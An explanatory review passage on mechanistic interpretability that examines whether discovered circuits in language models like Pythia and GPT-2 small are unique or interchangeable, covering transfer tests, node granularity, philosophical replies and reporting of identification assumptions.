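Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for interchangeability directly. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a prompt, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should answer D. All the words were random, and only their frequency in the training data varied, across four frequency bands and one mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

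In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with new words, two circuits from the same band had an index of only 0.39, so most of the apparent difference between rare and common words also appeared between repeated runs.

The transfer tests then showed that the circuits did nearly the same thing:

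- In the largest model, adding one band's edges to the core that all five conditions shared raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others.
- In every model except the smallest, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared core lacked.
- In the same four models, replacing the residual stream at the last position with that of a prompt from another band made the model give the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band did no better.

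Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". The model did reach its answer in later layers when the words were rare, but that difference was already present in the full model and didn't require a different circuit.

A second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, gave similar results. Edges from one frequency band worked almost as well on the others. They had a small but significant advantage on their own band in only one of the five models.

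#### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that closely resembles the switch example. The first token of each prompt is a cue that determines whether the model should copy its answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, while ablating the MLP blocks there impaired only the memorised table. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore knew, before searching for circuits, that the two rules used different components in these six models.

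| | Same cue, repeated runs | Different cues |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Transfer between circuits | Almost perfect | None |

Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The same tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least in small models where the separation is clear. Natural mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be more entangled.

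The tests could also miss small effects. Depending on the model, they had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points, but these disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. They take this as a sign that the original ablation had produced the advantages. However, zero ablation reduced the three largest models almost to chance performance, which left little room for any advantage to appear, so a small amount of specialisation remains possible.

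#### Keeping edges that the algorithm removed

Many researchers evaluate a circuit by keeping every edge that leaves one of its components, including edges that the discovery algorithm rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected edges. Including the rejected edges raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where the core reached only about 12% with the selected edges alone.

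Keeping every outgoing edge makes two circuits with the same components identical, even if their selected edges differ. They would then pass any transfer test, whether or not the selected edges perform the same function.

### Components, neurons and token positions

How similar two circuits look also depends on what counts as a node. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of nodes for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They called a circuit consistent if the same nodes recurred across prompts, and specific if ablating it harmed its own task more than ablating another task's circuit did.

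With attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, circuits were consistent across a task's prompts but not specific to the task. Nodes that appeared on at least half of a task's prompts typically made up 89% of each prompt's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. These figures use EAP-IG, and another scoring method gave an accuracy difference of 5.4 points.

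The result was reversed when the nodes were individual MLP neurons. Ablating a task's own circuit did far more harm than ablating another task's, but recurring neurons made up only about 4% of each prompt's circuit.

The two results are compatible because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons. If the model uses different neurons in a block for two prompts, the block appears in both circuits and the change doesn't show at the block level. MLP blocks made up most of some circuits, and more than 90% in the Gemma 2 models. The low consistency of neurons could come from real switching, redundant neurons or noise in the scores.

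Rai and colleagues kept individual edges to test whether a circuit was sufficient, and found that circuits for different tasks failed on each other's prompts. Li and Subramani found low specificity when they removed whole components to test whether those were necessary. These results can both hold, because two tasks can need the same MLP block while using different edges into and out of it.

A circuit can also change from one part of a prompt to another. Most automatic methods include an edge at every token position or at none. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out two problems with adding an edge's scores over positions:

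- An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero.
- An edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

They measured both problems on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Removing the signs before adding changed 17% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 4% when they used the same method on different samples of prompts. Ranking edges by their strongest position instead of their total also changed about 17%.

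Their own method treats each component at each position as a separate node. Prompts of different lengths don't line up position by position, so the method divides each prompt into spans that play the same role across prompts. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject of a sentence about how long something lasted. On the year-completion task, their circuits performed as well as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. The method still adds scores within a span, so opposite effects on two words of the same phrase can cancel.

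Bayat Makou and colleagues did not separate positions when searching for circuits, so two frequency bands could use the same edge at different positions and still appear interchangeable. In a rough check, the bands differed slightly more in where they used edges than repeated runs did.

### A new mechanism or an interchangeable circuit?

The studies disagree partly because they changed different things and compared circuits in different ways.

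| Study | What changed | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Structure, complexity or subject matter | Transfer | Often fails in at least one direction |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | Overlap | Almost none between some templates |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Transfer and overlap | Low overlap, but good transfer |
| Li and Subramani | Individual prompts and tasks | Overlap and ablation | Depends on the size of the nodes |

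Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, so it isn't surprising that those circuits transferred. Changing the sentence structure can move the relevant words or add a step, which makes the network more likely to use different components.

Overlap predicts transfer poorly even within one study. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed both ways.

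Transfer results also need a common standard. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rare words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found on common words were 72% accurate on rare ones. Rai and colleagues might count this as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger. Consistent with this explanation, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models in the subject–verb task, where rare-word circuits were not systematically larger.

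The two toy networks show which tests can distinguish the explanations. Suppose a discovery algorithm returns {A} on prompts with S = 1 and {B} on prompts with S = 0. This result is correct for the switch network but arbitrary for the network with two copies, where Y = A or B. Let A and B both be 1 on these prompts, let ablation set them to 0, and let S keep its value throughout.

| Test | Switch | Two copies |
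|---|---|---|
| Compare the components A and B in the two circuits | No overlap | No overlap |
| Run {A} alone when S = 0 | Fails | Works |
| Run {B} alone when S = 1 | Fails | Works |
| Ablate A in the full network when S = 1 | Output changes | No change |
| Ablate A in the full network when S = 0 | No change | No change |
| Ablate A and B together | Output changes | Output changes |

The two networks have the same overlap but differ in transfer. Ablating each component in the full network then shows whether it is needed in only one context or has a substitute.

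In a real network, a failed transfer is weaker evidence because the circuit may be incomplete. Researchers can compare the failure with transfer between repeated runs on the same kind of prompt, using circuits of equal size and keeping only the selected edges. Rai and colleagues allowed for noise in the test prompts, but this allowance doesn't show how much a circuit would change if they repeated the search.

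If a circuit still fails to transfer, the next step is to ablate the edges unique to each circuit, separately and together, in the full model on both kinds of prompt. If the circuits are separate mechanisms, each ablation should damage performance on a different kind of prompt. If neither ablation does much harm alone but the two together do, the circuits can probably substitute for each other. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions would be good candidates for this test.

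Successful transfer doesn't guarantee that the internal signals are the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and others, who found that the same attention head kept its general role in the Mary-and-John task but carried different signals for different templates. To detect this difference, researchers have to swap the head's activation between templates and check whether later components still respond correctly.

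## Does a circuit explanation have to be unique?

Interchangeable circuits undermine an explanation only if the explanation claims to be the only one. The argument that they do undermine circuit research has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A mechanistic claim says which components produce a behaviour.
2. Incompatible circuits pass the tests that researchers usually apply.
3. Passing those tests therefore doesn't establish a mechanistic claim.

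### The two premises

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where it is located in the network. An explanation in terms of neurons and one in terms of whole layers simplify the network differently, so both can be right.

The first premise could mean that these three heads can produce the answer, though other heads may be able to as well. It could also mean, more strongly, that these three heads are the mechanism and no others can produce the answer. The argument works only against the stronger reading, which the usual phrase "the circuit" suggests.

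The second premise has good support. Exhaustive searches of tiny networks found many perfect circuits, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable ones in Pythia models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. It tests every subset of each group on natural-language questions and finds that more than one subset can be sufficient.

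*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network that some must produce nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences don't change the prediction. Suppose six edges add 5, 4, 1, 3, 2 and −10 to the right answer's lead, for a total of 5. The first edge alone gives a lead of 5, as do the second and third together, and the fourth and fifth. These three circuits share no edges, and none is a copy of another.

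An intervention can still distinguish these circuits. Ablating the first edge in the full network reduces the lead to 0, whereas the other two circuits imply no change. The second premise therefore concerns only the usual tests, and fewer circuits may pass stricter ones.

### The realist's reply: better tests will find the one algorithm

Realists hold that a trained network implements one particular algorithm, and that several circuits pass only because the tests are weak. They are right about the network with two copies of its input, where setting each copy to 1 rules out every circuit except {A, B}. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject realism, but points out that realists still face the identifiability problem, because they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

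So far, stricter tests have not always provided that evidence. Two different algorithms for XOR passed every swapping test in the same small network. A very flexible mapping between an algorithm and a network's activations can also score well even when the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison fits only some cases. If two circuits imply different results when a researcher sets a certain component, an experiment can decide between them. But if a neuron computes "not both" or "neither" depending on which activations we choose to count as "true", experiments can't settle which it computes. The network responds to each intervention in a definite way, but more than one simplified algorithm can fit those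 responses.

### The pragmatist's reply: prediction and control are enough

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should measure progress on proxy tasks, chosen so that success on them would help with an ultimate goal. According to Méloux and colleagues, this attitude helped settle a dispute about a method for locating variables in a network. Critics had objected that the method might work by activating dormant pathways. Defenders replied that the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

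But an explanation that is good enough for prediction may not be good enough for control. In the network with two copies, {A} predicts every output correctly, but ablating A won't stop the behaviour because B still works. Control requires knowing about the alternative sufficient circuits, though it doesn't require that there be only one.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to other situations. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers of internal activations that fail on new kinds of data. These failures show that pragmatists have to test their explanations on new data, but not that the explanations have to be unique, since two interchangeable circuits may both work on new data. Knowing the alternative circuits still helps a researcher choose tests, because the most informative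 prompts are those on which the circuits would behave differently.

Judging whether an explanation is useful also requires a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which linear classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers for every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers for the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

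### The third reply: choose the simplest circuit

A circuit researcher could prefer the simplest circuit that fits the data, as scientists often do with theories. This rules out circuits with useless edges, but it doesn't favor either {A} or {B}, which are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

Simplicity can also favour the wrong circuit. {A} is simpler than {A, B}, but only {A, B} responds to interventions as the network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a preference for simplicity as a restriction on the candidate circuits or a prior over them. On that view, researchers should report the preference as an assumption, because the network provides no evidence for it.

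### The fourth reply: the mechanism is what equivalent circuits share

When many circuits work equally well, the mechanism can't always be the components they share, because some circuits, such as {A} and {B}, share none. In the largest Pythia model, the edges shared by all five word-frequency conditions did poorly on their own.

A better approach is to look for a computation that different circuits share. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues that comparing single circuits is ill-defined, because a circuit can have several interpretations and several circuits can implement the same interpretation. It therefore compares families of circuits. It also describes a trade-off in which a more compressed interpretation has fewer competing alternatives but is implemented by more circuits, which makes it harder to establish that two interpretations are equivalent.

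All circuits that pass a test share the behaviour the test selected for, so a shared computation is informative only if it goes beyond that behaviour. {A} and {B} both copy the input to the output, which is a real if modest description of how the network works. In the XOR network, the two algorithms had different intermediate steps, so they may have shared little more than the truth table. Even when this reply succeeds, it gives up the claim about where the computation happens, and someone who wants to edit the network needs to know that.

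### Why an effect is not a location

Each reply works for some claims and fails for others, so a claim has to make clear which kind it is. In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues proposed that researchers do this by specifying three things:

- The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly, such as the average change in logit difference when three heads are ablated.
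- The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations used to measure it, such as replacing heads' outputs with their means.
- The *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that these manipulations can't tell apart.

They illustrate the last idea with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

Applied to circuits, the terms separate two statements:

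- **Evidence:** there is a set of components S whose ablation changes the average output.
- **Claim:** there is exactly one such set, up to equivalence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction. The effect of an ablation is identifiable because the researcher has fully specified the model and the intervention, but the location of the mechanism is not identifiable. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, ablating either one destroys it. Both effects are known exactly, but neither shows that the behaviour is located in one component.

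Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They used Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which runs from association to intervention to counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). A language model, with human oversight, compared the rung of each paper's method with the rung its wording suggested. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence.

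The sample was not random, and the result depends on the codebook's rules for interpreting verbs such as "encodes". The study also lists "the circuit" as wording that can suggest a counterfactual claim. But Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the gap between existence and uniqueness is not a difference between rungs.

### Can counterfactual claims about a network be checked?

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have answered if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in".

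Pearl's method for such questions has three steps:

1. Use what happened to infer the values of the unobserved background factors.
2. Change the variable in question.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it, with the background factors held fixed.

In medicine, the first step is the hard one, because nobody can observe every factor that made Ted, the asbestos patient, ill, or rerun his life without asbestos. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

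For a neural network, however, the researcher has that model and already knows the only background factor, the prompt. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) explains that once the background factors are known, a counterfactual can be computed in the ordinary way, by applying the intervention in that one "world". In a small example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a network's first hidden value on one input is −0.34 and its output is −1.2, which means "false". Setting the hidden value to 1.34 and rerunning the same input changes the output to 0.48, which means "true".

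The researcher can also check the answer to the Eiffel Tower question. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the patch replaces the whole residual stream, every later layer computes exactly what it would for the Colosseum prompt, so the model must give its Colosseum answer. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher can compare the output probabilities, which are not random.

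The view that counterfactuals are largely unverifiable is therefore too strong for a network whose weights are available. It is more plausible for other kinds of counterfactual:

- **Concepts:** "Would the model have refused if it had represented the request as harmful?" depends on a mapping from the concept to activations, which may itself not be identifiable.
- **Changes with natural causes:** A patch can create a state that no prompt would produce. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) instead changes the input and runs it through the unmodified network, which answers a different question.
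- **Other prompts:** Rerunning one prompt reveals nothing certain about the next.

A researcher also has to decide whether to let later components respond to the change, because the total effect and the direct effect are answers to different counterfactual questions.

Joshi and colleagues define S as necessary on a given prompt if ablating it would have changed the answer. We can check this by rerunning the prompt, but that doesn't make a circuit unique. In the network with two copies, we already know the outcome of every ablation, and {A} and {B} still reproduce the network's behaviour equally well.

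### An audit of stated assumptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) examines whether researchers state the assumptions that their causal claims need. It lists three for activation patching: the circuit includes all the relevant pathways, patching doesn't activate dormant parallel pathways, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

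The audit has two main parts. In the first, one person coded ten papers chosen to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into simpler features), causal abstraction and probing. In the second, two people independently coded 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details such as title and venue.

| | Ten papers, one coder | Thirty abstracts, two coders |
|---|---|---|
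| Section devoted to identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Partial discussion of assumptions | 6 | Coders often disagreed |
| Score such as circuit faithfulness used as causal support without stating assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 to 26, depending on the rule |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence, because an abstract can't show whether the full paper has such a section. The coders also agreed only modestly, scoring 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score for them, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu warn against treating either sample as an estimate for the whole field.

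They judge the Mary-and-John study too harshly. They code it as having no test that could have counted against its claim, and write that it never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues didn't list that possibility as an assumption, but they did address it through their search for missed heads and their completeness tests.

Lin and Liu recommend that authors state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They acknowledge that these disclosures could become boilerplate.

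### Certifying a score

A claim also needs a reliable number. Researchers often check a score while an experiment is running and stop when it looks good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published a method in July that allows for this. The researcher first defines the target as

average of score(input, intervention) over stated distributions of inputs and interventions

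where each score lies between 0 and 1. The method then produces a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average. The researcher can therefore look at any time and stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

In the more efficient version, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar for each possible value of the average and bets repeatedly against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the method rules out any value for which the gambler reaches 20. After 2,000 tests on the Mary-and-John task, this gave a margin of about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for a simpler method.

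Asiaee tested circuits of different sizes in GPT-2 small by copying the clean outputs of each circuit's heads into a corrupted run and measuring how much of the logit difference this restored.

| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Tests to certify at least 0.90 | Tests to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
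| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

All five circuits pass at both thresholds, so certification doesn't determine which one is the mechanism. Asiaee states explicitly that the method solves the estimation problem but not the identification problem. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as exactly 100%, which hides overshooting, a common problem with circuits for this task.

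The stated interventions can matter more than the statistics. Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of a handwritten-digit classifier, then compared the reduced network with the original while swapping unit values between images. With one removal method, the two networks agreed in 99% of tests when each remaining unit's value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 69% when the chance was 50%.

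### A circuit claim rewritten

A typical circuit claim might read: "These 26 attention heads are the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences with the right name."

Lin and Liu would have the authors add the assumption that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways. The backup heads show that this assumption is false for this circuit. A more accurate version drops the word "the" and reports the alternatives, using results from the original study and later tests of it:

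In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 26 attention heads is enough to reproduce most of the model's preference for the right name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". When every other head's output is replaced with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names, the average logit difference is 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. Ablating edges instead of heads gives a median score well above 100%. Other circuits also pass this test. A smaller one comes within 0.1 of the full model, and removing about a fifth of the 26-head circuit's edges makes little difference to how closely it matches the model. Heads outside the circuit can also matter once others are gone: when the same heads are removed from the circuit and the model, their logit differences can differ by as much as 3.09. These results don't show that only these 26 heads can produce the behaviour, or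 that the model uses them for differently worded sentences.
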